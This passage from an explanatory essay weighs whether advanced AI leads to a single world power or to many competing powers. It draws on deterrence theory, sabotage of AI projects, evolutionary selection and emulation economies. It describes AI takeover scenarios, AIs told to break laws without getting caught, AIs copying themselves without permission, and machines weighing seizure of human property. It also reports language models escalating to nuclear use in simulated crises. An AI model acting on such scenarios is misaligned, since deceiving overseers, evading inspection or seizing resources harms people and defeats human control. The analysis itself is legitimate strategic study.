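The dates depend heavily on the choice of curve. A state that covers all the land also contains all the people, so the two measures should reach one in the same year, but the newer estimates are 1,300 years apart. Taagepera had earlier fitted the size of the largest states with a curve that flattens as it approaches the world's total land area. On that curve, no stable, almost worldwide empire would be expected within the next thousand years.

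The trend has also reversed. At one point after 1600, the largest empire held about 25 percent of the world's land, so the effective number by area was then at most 1/0.25², or 16. By 1997 it was 24. The number of countries grew more sharply, from 54 in 1914 to 76 in 1949, and has since passed 190 (Ventura 2018). Trade nevertheless grew to record levels after 1950, as countries signed treaties and joined bodies such as the World Trade Organization. *Accelerating Global State Formation and Global Democracy* still argues that there is a long-term movement towards a global state, but that growth through ever larger dominant powers has stalled because no existing state is large enough to replace the United States.

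The sudden jumps in Taagepera's data may support Bostrom's case better than the average trend does. State sizes rose abruptly around 3000 BC, 600 BC and AD 1600, and Taagepera links the jump around 600 BC in the Middle East to the invention of light cavalry. Advanced AI might cause another jump. But all three earlier jumps left many separate states, so they don't show that the next would leave only one.

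### A technological lead

Bostrom also argues that an agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (building machines atom by atom) could stop others from catching up. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, whether a lead is decisive depends on how long the lag lasts and how long an attack and a defence take.

Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, points out that a scientific breakthrough takes time to become power. Chemists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in July 1945, and even then the United States did not gain control of the world. Rivals can use such a delay to prepare a countermeasure, which is usually easier than achieving domination. This is a good reason to expect that many breakthroughs won't lead to domination. The American example is weaker evidence about a superintelligence,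 because the United States never used its monopoly to disarm every potential rival by force, and Wu accepts that a superintelligence might lack the inhibitions that restrain human organisations.

A leader may also face several opponents acting together. If it has 40 percent of all military power and two rivals have 30 percent each, it may be able to defeat either one alone but not both. For this and other reasons, *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) describes the conditions for a singleton as "quite constraining", though it calls the evidence weak and circumstantial.

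### Surveillance and cryptography

Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and mind-control technology would help a ruler find and stop challengers. Bostrom counts all of these in favour of a singleton. But some of the same tools could help independent powers keep their promises to each other. Assadi suggests in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that advanced lie detection might promote coordination. Two powers have less need of a common ruler if each can inspect the other, but surveillance favours domination if only one can.

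Bostrom acknowledges that as more of life and the economy moves online, encryption could make it harder to form a singleton that relies on strong central control. A sound cipher with well-protected keys could keep a conspiracy's plans secret even from a superintelligence. However, encryption hides information better than it hides machinery. A data centre still draws power and gives off heat, so a ruler could find it and shut it down without reading anything on its computers. Singletons that form by agreement might benefit from cryptography, since members could use digital signatures to check that an order came from their joint authority. Cryptography therefore seems more likely to affect which kind of singleton forms than to rule singletons out.

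### The demand for coordination

A singleton could solve problems that independent powers may not be able to, such as arms races, or a race to colonise space that uses up most of the resources the colonists hoped to gain. Bostrom expects support for a singleton to grow if these problems become more pressing. A catastrophe could speed this up, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations.

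However, neither body came close to being a singleton, and the need for coordination doesn't always produce it. Assadi gives the example of the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people per acre, so farmers tended to win conflicts over land. Most people would probably not have chosen the change, but they had no way to act together to prevent it. Assadi also says that competition could be limited without a world government, either by strong coordination between independent powers or by an advantage for defenders so large that each power can ignore the pressure to compete. Bostrom acknowledges that people may resist a singleton if creating it would be too costly or dangerous.

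His hypothesis is easier to believe because it covers so many outcomes. A world republic, a treaty authority, a universal moral code or a victorious machine would each make it true, whenever it arose. "More likely than not" is a reasonable judgement about that whole range, although his reasons support it only modestly. They support the narrower prediction that one machine will defeat all the others much less.

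### Can a large agent hold together?

An agent that has defeated every outside rival might still break up. In Palladium's *God Hates Singletons*, Wolf Tivy argues that minds and states stay united only while they work against outside resistance. A world ruler has no outside enemy to keep its factions together, so they begin to compete for control. Armies, intelligence agencies and cities have conflicting practical interests even when they agree on ultimate values, and Tivy expects the same of a machine's parts. A singleton might also have to build two rival kinds of technology to learn which works better, and the two would then compete for resources.

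Tivy adds that an agent's success undermines its values, because they rest on assumptions about a world that the agent is changing. Liberty, for example, was a clearer idea in eighteenth-century America than it is today. A machine might try to solve these problems by proving that its later versions and copies will keep its goals. But to Tivy, results such as Gödel's incompleteness theorems suggest that no consistent system of calculation can fully model its own consequences. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for designs that would provably stay coherent, and did not find one.

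The mathematical argument is the weakest part of this case. A system may be unable to prove everything about its own future and still keep the same goal in practice. Two copies can also cooperate without a complete theory of themselves. The program described earlier, which holds back if its opponent's program is identical, only has to compare two texts. The argument about factions is harder to dismiss, and history can't settle it. Large states have often kept internal peace for long periods, but all of them had outside rivals, which Tivy thinks held them together.

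*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman 2010) describes a way to avoid factions. A brain emulation is software that reproduces the behaviour of a particular human brain. An emulation's owners could save it, test copies in staged situations, inspect their software and select a version with reliable loyalties. They could then run billions of copies of that version as soldiers, officials and police. After a short period of work, they would delete each copy, before experience could change its values, and replace it with a fresh one. Shulman uses "superorganism" for a group whose members accept deletion for a shared aim.

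Superorganisms could make a singleton more likely in two ways. First, they would be more willing to fight. Suppose a surprise attack would destroy an enemy completely, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. People who cared about their own survival would regard this as a disaster, whereas a superorganism could replace its lost members afterwards. Second, superorganisms could unite peacefully. Two that distrust each other could form inspection teams with copies from both sides, and each member could raise the alarm if it found a violation. The teams would be limited to short, public messages, and regular resets would erase any secrets they had learned. Shulman thinks many superorganisms could form a singleton by extending this system.

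Robin Hanson replies in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are hard to maintain and don't guarantee coordination. The parts of a large system have to adapt to different conditions, and their values may change in the process. A group that keeps resetting its members to one saved version loses much of what they learn, since there may be no easy way to combine the skills of many specialised copies in one mind. Hanson also thinks that property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same gains with less effort. Emulations might therefore form larger organisations than people do, without forming one that covers the world.

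Hanson's objection applies more to a whole economy than to a police force. The parts of a singleton that run its factories and laboratories can change and disagree, as long as the part that enforces the peace stays loyal. Inspectors probably need to learn less than researchers do, so resetting them loses less. But identical inspectors share the same weaknesses, so a faction that learned to deceive one could deceive them all. Verified copies would make internal division less likely, but not impossible.

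### Would a singleton last?

Bostrom says only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent every internal challenge. Human empires have not come close to this. In Taagepera's data, large states stayed above half of their peak size for a median of 130 years, and this figure did not change over 5,000 years, even though communication and administration improved greatly. If a world state faced the same risk of collapse each year and had an even chance of lasting 130 years, its chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 0.5 percent.

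A machine could avoid some of the causes of this short life. Assadi points out that a general AI need not age or die, so it would have no successors with different views. It could correct errors in its stored values, copy itself as a precaution, and return to an earlier state if its goals began to drift. It would also have no foreign enemies within reach, though it might later meet some if expansion through space brought it into contact with another civilisation.

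A singleton can last without keeping its values. *What is lock in* quotes the physicist Jess Riedel, who defines values as locked in if an AI singleton has values that do not change over time. A world democracy could remain in power for a million years while its citizens changed their minds about almost everything, so its values would not be locked in. A machine could also keep exactly the same values but lose control of the world.

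How long singletons last also affects how often one exists. Suppose that whenever no singleton exists, one has a 1 percent chance of forming in the next century. If singletons never break up, the chance that one exists after 10,000 years is 63 percent, and it keeps rising toward 100 percent. If each singleton instead has a 10 percent chance of breaking up in any century, one will exist only about 9 percent of the time in the long run.

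The singleton hypothesis is true if a singleton ever forms, so even a small constant chance per century would make it almost certain in the long run. But the chance could fall as rivals spread through space and become harder to attack. If it were 1 percent in the first century and halved every century after that, the total chance of a singleton ever forming would be less than 2 percent.

### What the argument still needs

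Four further premises would make the argument for a singleton valid:

- At some point, no more than one of the rivals, or one successor to them, remains as an independent power.
- At least one such power survives at that point.
- No outside power within its reach can challenge it.
- It can control its domain and prevent threats from within.

If the first two premises are true, exactly one power remains, and if the other two are also true, that power meets Bostrom's definition of a singleton. If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 41 percent. The total probability of a singleton could be higher, since one could also form in other ways, such as through a universal moral code.

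These premises imply a singleton whether or not the rivals' goals are compatible. Incompatible goals matter only as evidence for or against the premises. They support the first by giving each rival a reason to end the other's independence. That reason is strongest when no division would satisfy both, as with two evenly matched machines that have increasing returns. It is much weaker for machines that need little, or that would lose more by fighting than they would gain. But the more willing the rivals are to fight, the more likely they are to destroy each other, which would make the second premise false.

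## A world of a few rival powers

Several rivals can coexist for a long time even if each would prefer to rule alone. Suppose that the paperclip machine has 40 percent of all military power, the thumbtack machine 35 percent and a staple machine 25 percent. Suppose also that the stronger side always wins a war, loses nothing in the fighting and takes everything the loser had.

The paperclip machine can beat either rival alone but loses to both together, because their combined share is 60 percent. If it attacks the thumbtack machine, the staple machine has good reason to join the defence, because a victorious paperclip machine would have 75 percent of all power and could then defeat the staple machine too. For the same reason, the thumbtack machine should defend the staple machine if that is attacked first. Political scientists call this balancing, and it works even if the allies' final goals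 are incompatible.

The allies also have reason to stop before they destroy the leader. If they won and divided its 40 percent equally, the thumbtack machine would have 55 percent and the staple machine 45, and no third power would be left to protect the staple machine. The staple machine therefore does better to contain the paperclip machine than to destroy it.

### How a balance breaks down

The leader, the paperclip machine, may try to recruit one of its opponents against the other. Suppose it offers the staple machine 15 of the thumbtack machine's 35 points for joining an attack. The staple machine would rise from 25 to 40 percent, but the paperclip machine would have 60 percent and would no longer need an ally. Once only two machines are left, each needs half of all power to be safe, so the staple machine should insist on 25 of the 35 points. The paperclip machine would get the other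 10, and each would end up with 50 percent.

A balance of power can therefore outlast one of its members, as when Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland among themselves in the eighteenth century. A partner might also accept less than it needs because it is short-sighted or trusts a promise that the leader will have no reason to keep.

Fast growth can end a balance of power without any such deal. If the paperclip machine doubles its power every month while its two rivals take two months, it overtakes them combined after about five weeks, so an alliance that takes six weeks to negotiate comes too late.

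Secrecy has a similar effect, since rivals can balance only against power they know about. A paperclip machine with 40 visible units of power needs a hidden reserve of 21 to beat opponents with 60. But secrecy can also protect the weak. As Wu points out, a leader may not know that some of its competitors exist, so it can't disable them.

In larger groups, each rival may also be tempted to leave the fighting to the others. Suppose a leader with 40 percent faces four rivals with 15 percent each. Any three of them can defeat it, so each may hope to stay out, but if two do, the leader wins. This temptation is weaker with three powers, because the leader's two opponents both know that neither can win alone.

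Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* describes the AI world as currently bipolar among states. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's GPU cluster performance, a measure of the computing power available to train and run AI models, and China had 15 percent. By that measure, all other countries together could not outweigh the United States. But computing power is not military power, and China's nuclear weapons would still deter an attack.

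### Deterrence by retaliation

A power that is too weak to win a war can still prevent one if it can strike back after an attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the attacker's choice in a formula. Let π be the chance that a first strike destroys the victim's ability to retaliate, V the value of success to the attacker, D the damage from retaliation if the strike fails, and I a cost the attacker pays in either case. Attacking is worthwhile when

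V > (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Suppose I is 10 and D is 100. If a first strike has a 90 percent chance of disarming the victim, an attacker gains on average whenever victory is worth more than about 22. If the chance is only 10 percent, victory has to be worth more than 1,000. Peace therefore depends heavily on weapons that can survive a surprise attack.

Attackers with diminishing returns to resources are easier to deter, for the same reason that they prefer a guaranteed half of the universe to an even chance of all of it. A machine with square-root utility that already holds half, and would lose it all in a failed attack, gains by attacking only if its chance of disarming its rival is above about 71 percent.

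Advanced AI could make retaliation either easier or harder. A machine with copies in a thousand places would be difficult to disarm. But *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports fears that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. It also cites Fearon's view that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence used them. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) also sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence. Even unfounded fears can be dangerous, because a state that expects a disarming strike may shoot first in a crisis.

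*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that deterrence fails altogether in the race to build artificial general intelligence. A country that holds back doesn't make a global catastrophe less likely, because its rival can go ahead anyway. The size of the catastrophe therefore has no effect on the decision to race. This conclusion depends on assuming that a country that waits cannot stop its rival.

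### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes such a way. If one state seemed about to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Since each state knows this, none can safely try. The proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), is named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Possible measures range from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks to missile strikes on data centres.

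Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the means of sabotage already exist. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers can't easily put them underground. Most AI companies have weak security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years.

Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney argue that AI sabotage lacks four of the seven conditions that make nuclear deterrence effective: a clear line that a rival must not cross, visible warning, certainty about who attacked, and a shared understanding of the rules. A state could approach superintelligence in small steps, none of which would seem to justify an attack.

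In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM works by stopping a project before it succeeds, not by retaliating afterwards, so sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who carried it out. They also propose a specific threshold for sabotage, which a state would cross by letting a large fleet of AI systems design the next generation without human researchers. The threshold does not have to be exact. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They never said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid.

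That is a good answer on attribution, but the project is still hard to observe. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published by AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold warns that rivals may misjudge each other's progress or miss a sudden advance. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis argues that automated research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections give months to years, and that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence. They would reduce that danger through inspections and other verification. But if Abecassis is right about the speed, inspectors would have to enforce a much earlier limit.

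Another objection, from the RAND political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues, is that a state that gives in to the threat loses its AI programme, which is roughly what it would lose if it defied the threat and was sabotaged. Suppose a project costs 10 and dominance is worth 1,000. Even a 2 percent chance of escaping sabotage is worth 20, so the project is still worth attempting. The threat deters only if sabotage is almost certain to work or if failure brings some further loss, such as a wider war. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against attack would take money and time, and that a state that insisted on doing so would reveal its intentions and justify stronger measures against it. These obstacles may slow a determined state, but they wouldn't necessarily stop it.

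It is also unclear whether anyone would carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so sabotaging an American project would be a grave risk. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something apparently harmless. But they add that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that either country might take such a risk if its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, favour deterrence but warn that it would become dangerously unstable if projects grew so resistant to sabotage that only missiles could stop them.

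Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* puts the chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI by at least six months at about 25 percent. This is the product of three estimates: a 70 percent chance that China would expect to become almost powerless if the United States alone had superintelligence, a 60 percent chance that China would then attack American AI projects and cause a delay of that length, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. But the first two estimates alone make the chance of the delay at least 42 percent, and 25 percent is the chance that the United States also backs down.

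A leading state could try to convince its rivals that sabotage is unnecessary. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) suggest that the United States could lower the risk of a preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten its adversaries. Delaney doubts that anything a state did beforehand could bind it once it was dominant, though it might build its AI systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments.

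MAIM is a plan for states that don't yet have superintelligence, and it depends on large, visible data centres. Between two finished superintelligences, sabotage would work only while each relied on hardware that the other could find and break. If both had spread copies of themselves widely, neither could stop the other's research, but it would also be hard for either to destroy the other in a first strike.

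### Language models in simulated crises

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested how current AI systems behave as rivals by having three language models play the leaders of opposing nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match. The options ran from complete surrender to full nuclear war. The table shows how often each model reached each of three levels of escalation.

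| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened strategic nuclear strikes or went further | Full nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The percentages come from small samples, since each model appeared only 14 times, counting both sides of the game it played against itself. Full nuclear war, the highest level, occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen something less extreme, and a rule that simulated accidents escalated its choice. In the third, Gemini chose full nuclear war deliberately.

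More strikingly, no model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession, even when it was losing badly. Deadlines also seemed to matter. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its appearances in games without a deadline and in all of those with one. This fits the theory that restraint weakens when there is no later round in which an attack could be punished, though the games with deadlines also had different storylines.

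A much larger test found far less nuclear use. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country and the wording and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In military crisis scenarios, the models recommended either a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model, but they recommended nuclear use itself in less than 2 percent.

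The two studies measure different things. A player that used nuclear weapons in 2 percent of its decisions would use them at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, roughly the average length of Payne's games. That explains only part of the gap. The studies also used different models and scenarios, and the models in the larger test answered single multiple-choice questions without facing an opponent. Their answers also varied between runs. All five runs agreed on only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and on 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

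Neither study is much of a guide to rival superintelligences. The models were playing roles assigned by a prompt, and may have been imitating what people have written about nuclear crises. A system that answers the same question differently from one run to the next doesn't behave like an agent with a fixed utility function. Payne's players could send signals but could not inspect each other's programs or merge, which may be the most important ways for machines to avoid a war. The results are more useful as a warning about relying on current models for advice in a crisis.

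### Dividing the Earth

Powers that can't defeat one another may agree on who gets what. On Earth, however, dividing the land equally could leave one side much more powerful than the other. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which Rendall and colleagues already consider a possible cause of war between China and the United States. Any border would put Taiwan's chip factories on one side or the other. The two sides would also be so close that each would have to stay ready to retaliate. A missile can reach another continent in about half an hour, and a computer attack can do so in less than a second.

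A division also binds only those who accept it. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed on a line through the Atlantic that divided newly discovered lands between them. England and France had not signed the treaty, and they later founded colonies in North America, on Spain's side of the line. If the paperclip and thumbtack machines divided everything between them, the staple machine would have no reason to respect their border.

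### Defence between the stars

Space offers far more to divide than Earth, and borders there may be easier to defend. An attacker has to carry its weapons across light years, or build them after it arrives, while the defender can use all the energy and matter around its own star. To capture the star system intact, the attacker also has to slow down, which takes fuel and makes its ships easier to hit.

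The defender may also have a long warning if the attack travels well below the speed of light. Suppose an enemy launches from 100 light years away at half the speed of light. The light from the launch arrives after 100 years and the ships after 200, so the defender has a century to prepare. At 99 percent of the speed of light, the ships arrive only about a year after the light does. If the defender misses the launch, it may have no warning.

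The case for defence is therefore stronger against capture than against destruction. An attacker that only wants to destroy its rival needn't slow down, and even a small object does enormous damage at such speeds. The paperclip machine could destroy a colony first and collect the metal later. A defender could reduce this danger by spreading beyond one planet, but distance might not be enough to protect a defender with one star from an attacker with a thousand.

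If defence does have the advantage, whoever settles a star first can usually keep it, and a small lead in launching could be very valuable. Suppose the paperclip machine sends ships in every direction one year before the thumbtack machine does, and at the same speed. The paperclip machine then reaches every star a year ahead of its rival. If it can build its defences within that year, it gets every star.

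Faster ships can overturn this result. If the first fleet travels at 90 percent of the speed of light and a second leaves a year later at 99 percent, the first reaches only the stars within about 10 light years before the second overtakes it. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away, so the faster fleet could leave 250,000 years later and still arrive there first. Launching first is therefore decisive only if the ships are already close to the greatest possible speed, or if the leader can keep its rivals from launching for a very long time.

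A power that could not conquer its rivals might still manage such a blockade. The paperclip machine might be unable to invade the thumbtack machine's territory but able to shoot down its ships as they left, or to control most of the energy they needed. But the paperclip machine would have only 40 percent of all power, and a blockade would give its two opponents a strong reason to unite against it and attack before its own ships were out of reach. The three machines could avoid that war by agreeing to launch on the same day into separate parts of the sky, if each could check that the others had launched nothing earlier.

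## A world of many competing systems

Three powers can watch one another and combine against the strongest, but a million agents can't easily do that. If the agents can also copy themselves, the outcome may depend less on their goals than on which ones multiply fastest.

Two hypothetical populations of machines start with equal resources. The first reinvests everything and grows by 10 percent a period. The second could grow just as fast, but it spends part of its resources on its aims and grows by 8 percent. After n periods, the second population's share of the total is 1.08ⁿ / (1.08ⁿ + 1.10ⁿ).

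| Periods | Second population's share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 14% |
| 250 | 1% |
| 500 | 0.01% |

Neither population attacks the other, and nobody has to want this result. The second population does well in absolute terms, growing to about 2,200 times its original size in 100 periods. But its small share becomes dangerous when something both populations need runs short, because the first can then outbid or overpower the second.

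This is natural selection, and it doesn't require living things. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, uses three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. The Price equation describes how quickly a trait then changes. If copies are exact, the change in the trait's average over one period is

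Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where z is the trait, w is the factor by which its bearers multiply, and a bar marks an average. Let z be the percentage of resources that a population spends on its aims, 0 for the first and 2 for the second. At the start the covariance is −0.01 and the average growth factor is 1.09, so average spending falls by about 0.009 percentage points in the first period.

Competition can select against spending on a goal without selecting against the goal itself. If the second population reinvests everything for 100 periods and only then starts on its aims, it still holds half of all resources when it begins. A patient agent with a linear goal, such as the paperclip machine, would do this. Selection removes agents that can't wait or whose goals change along the way. But if the competition never ends, the patient agent keeps reinvesting and never makes its paperclips.

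### The race to the stars

Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, works out what such a race could do to interstellar settlement. In his model, a ship called a seed lands at an "oasis", such as a star, and builds a colony, which later launches seeds of its own. The main assumptions are:

- Nobody can enforce ownership of an unsettled oasis, so the first seed to land gets it.
- Colonies have different values, or their values can mutate, and each colony can act on its own.
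- Technology no longer improves.
- The race lasts long enough for selection to determine who is at the frontier.

At the frontier, where every oasis is still free, a colony can expect to found this many new ones:

G = R / (C × A)

Here R is the amount of resources the colony can put into seeds, C is the amount one seed requires, and A is the number of seeds the colony must launch for one to survive the journey. If G is greater than 1, the colony has a surplus. Some colonies will use it to launch seeds sooner or send them further. Their descendants will pull ahead while still growing in number, and will become the frontier. This continues until G equals 1, when everything a colony produces yields, on average, one surviving successor, even if the colony can launch a trillion seeds.

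By the same reasoning, a frontier colony would spend far more resources on tougher seeds. Suppose the danger per light year is constant and one seed in a trillion survives the flight. Halving that danger would let one in a million survive, so the colony would spend up to a million times as many resources on each tougher seed.

Hanson compares the frontier to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves the thick trunks mostly untouched. Colonists in a hurry ignore resources that take too long to exploit, and a slower wave of settlers with different values might live on what remains. Hanson says he has not examined this possibility carefully.

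The result depends heavily on the number of generations. If each flight covers 10 light years, a line of colonies needs 100 million generations to cross a billion light years, which gives selection plenty of time to work. *Space races* contrasts this with long-range settlement, in which ships fly much further, so there are few generations. Machines can also check their copies against one another and correct errors, so the paperclip machine's ships might still have its goal when they arrive.

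Keeping that goal need not slow them much either. If carrying a description of it slowed a fleet by one part in a trillion, the fleet would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over 10 billion light years. The race also has an end, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. Two machines that copy themselves faithfully could therefore race at full speed and start making paperclips and thumbtacks afterwards. They would still waste resources they could have saved by agreeing to go more slowly. In Hanson (2008), the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era, and Hanson notes that living things coordinate only locally, within a body or a tribe.

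### An economy of copied minds

Selection could also work through wages. In *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson, 1994), people learn to make brain emulations before they can build human-level AI. One emulation is a contract lawyer who wouldn't mind having a copy, as long as the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. A lender pays for the copy's hardware and takes repayment from its wages. The lawyer can keep making copies until wages fall to the lowest level the copies will accept. Other lawyers lose their jobs, and many of those who remain are copies of one person.

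Lenders would speed this up by looking for capable people who would work for very little, since those people would be the most likely to repay. The values of a few unusual people could soon become the values of most of the population. Hanson expects the winners to give up whatever doesn't add to their productivity. He doesn't expect them to copy themselves recklessly, because families that did so would end up with less wealth in the long run.

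Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each type of job would fall to the cost of running the hardware, plus a share of the cost of training, plus whatever it takes to get two productive emulations to compete for the job. Suppose hardware costs $100 a month and training one lawyer costs $10 million. If 100,000 copies share that training cost over 100 months, it adds only $1 a month to each copy's wage. A person who has to pay for food and housing can't compete with an emulated lawyer who works for a little over $101 a month.

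Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that almost all wages would be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and its upkeep once there were 1,000 scanned people competing for jobs and 1,000 useful ways to adjust their minds. Such workers would be poor but need not be hungry or in pain. Strict worldwide limits on copying could keep wages higher, but Hanson thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage.

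A review on Econlib (2016) objects to Hanson's detailed predictions, which assume that emulations would behave much like ordinary people. It argues that employers would mostly copy the most robot-like people, humble workaholics with little personal life. This objection strengthens the case that selection would decide which values survive.

Total wealth would grow, so people who owned a good share of the economy could become richer even as their wages collapsed. People who owned nothing could be ruined. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* makes a similar argument about AI workers that doesn't depend on emulations. If the supply of labour grows much faster than the supply of machines, buildings and railways, each extra worker adds less output. In a standard model in which capital earns a third of income, a thousandfold increase in labour and a tenfold increase in capital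 would cut wages by 78 percent. That calculation treats people and AI systems as interchangeable and ignores improvements in technology, which would push wages up.

### Does selection favour selfish AI?

Hendrycks argues that natural selection could shape AI systems even while people are still building them. He expects competition to push companies and armies to hand more decisions to AI and check those decisions less, which gives natural selection more influence over the outcome. He also argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

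Hendrycks uses "selfishness" to mean behaviour that spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, which makes the mothers mate again sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear.

In his main example, one company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its AI not to get caught. The second AI can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things the first refuses to do, so it does better and other companies copy it. AI systems could go through many generations in one human generation, so such traits might spread quickly. On this view, it isn't enough for some developers to build considerate systems, because the less considerate ones will outcompete them.

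The example assumes that nobody rewards the stricter AI for its restraint. Suppose cheating would raise a company's profits by 2 percent, but customers who could verify that its AI was unable to cheat would raise them by 5 percent. The honest company then grows faster. Being willing to cheat is an advantage only while customers can't detect it, so the advantage depends largely on how well outsiders can inspect an AI system.

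Domestic animals are another counterexample. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, but people bred them for obedience as well as strength. Developers and customers can select AI systems in a similar way. Hendrycks answers that an AI that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful. This is a serious problem when buyers can't tell the difference. The comparison with dogs fails altogether once AI systems copy themselves without anyone's permission.

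There may also be less variation for selection to act on than Hendrycks expects, because a few models could do most of the work done by AI. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents running the same model independently gave a new branch of code the same name. But users can give copies of one model very different instructions, which is the source of variation in Hendrycks's example.

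The pressure Hendrycks identifies is real but not irresistible. He proposes to counter it by designing AI systems' motivations carefully, limiting what the systems can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation. These measures have to cover nearly all the competitors, or the rest will gain by ignoring them.

### A market under law

AI agents might instead own property, sign contracts and compete by offering better services, while courts and police stop them from stealing. Under such rules, the paperclip and thumbtack machines could both buy steel without either having to defeat the other.

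In his essay on uploads, Hanson argues that uploads should live and work with everyone else and use the same banks and markets, because revolts are more common where groups live apart or where one enslaves another. He gives the example of short people, who don't kill all the tall people because some of their best friends are tall and because they know that blond people might be next and the killing might not stop there.

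Even if machines have no friends, they might leave people's property alone because seizing it could start a war among them. Suppose people own 2 percent of all wealth, and seizing it would carry a 5 percent chance of a war that destroyed half of everything. The machines would then expect to lose about 2.5 percent to gain 2, so respecting people's property would be the better choice. But if the machines could coordinate well enough to reduce the risk of war to 1 percent, their expected loss would be only about 0.5 percent, less than they would gain from the seizure.

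Such an order therefore needs machines that cooperate well enough to punish thieves but not well enough to rob people together. It also needs enforcers that no coalition can defeat and that can act as fast as the agents they police. Anthropic points out that today's agents lack even the ordinary human safeguards of a reputation to protect, courts to settle disputes, and colleagues who remember their past behavior.

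Copying makes ordinary law harder to apply. An agent could borrow money, transfer it to a copy and shut itself down. Hanson suggests that lenders could refuse credit to any upload whose copies had deliberately defaulted, and that the law could hold all copies responsible for any one copy's crimes. Elections would also need new rules, since an agent could otherwise gain a million votes by making a million copies overnight.

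### Production without people

A market could operate legally and still stop serving people. In a 2021 essay, Critch describes companies that use AI to automate their management. Companies with fewer human managers make decisions faster and grow faster, so their competitors automate too. They increasingly trade with one another and form what Critch calls a production web, which makes goods that are useful mainly to other automated companies. People find it harder and harder to understand what the companies are doing. Eventually the companies use up things that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

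No company in this story sets out to harm anyone. If one executive refuses to automate, a competitor takes the customers and the process continues. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that leads to roughly the same result whichever agents carry it out. Making each AI obedient to its own company would not stop it, because the harm comes from how the companies interact.

The companies still have human owners, who don't want to suffocate, but an owner who stops one company gives up its profits and has little effect on the air. A law limiting every company's pollution would solve this problem, so the story depends on regulators failing, whether because they don't understand the production web, depend on its income or compete with other countries for its factories. This seems possible, but people would have many years to notice conditions getting worse, unless automated growth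 was extremely fast.

### What groups of present-day agents do

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* sorts the failures of groups of agents into miscoordination, where agents with the same goal fail to work together; conflict, where agents with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, where agents cooperate when they should be competing, for instance by fixing prices. Experiments on current language models have produced all three.

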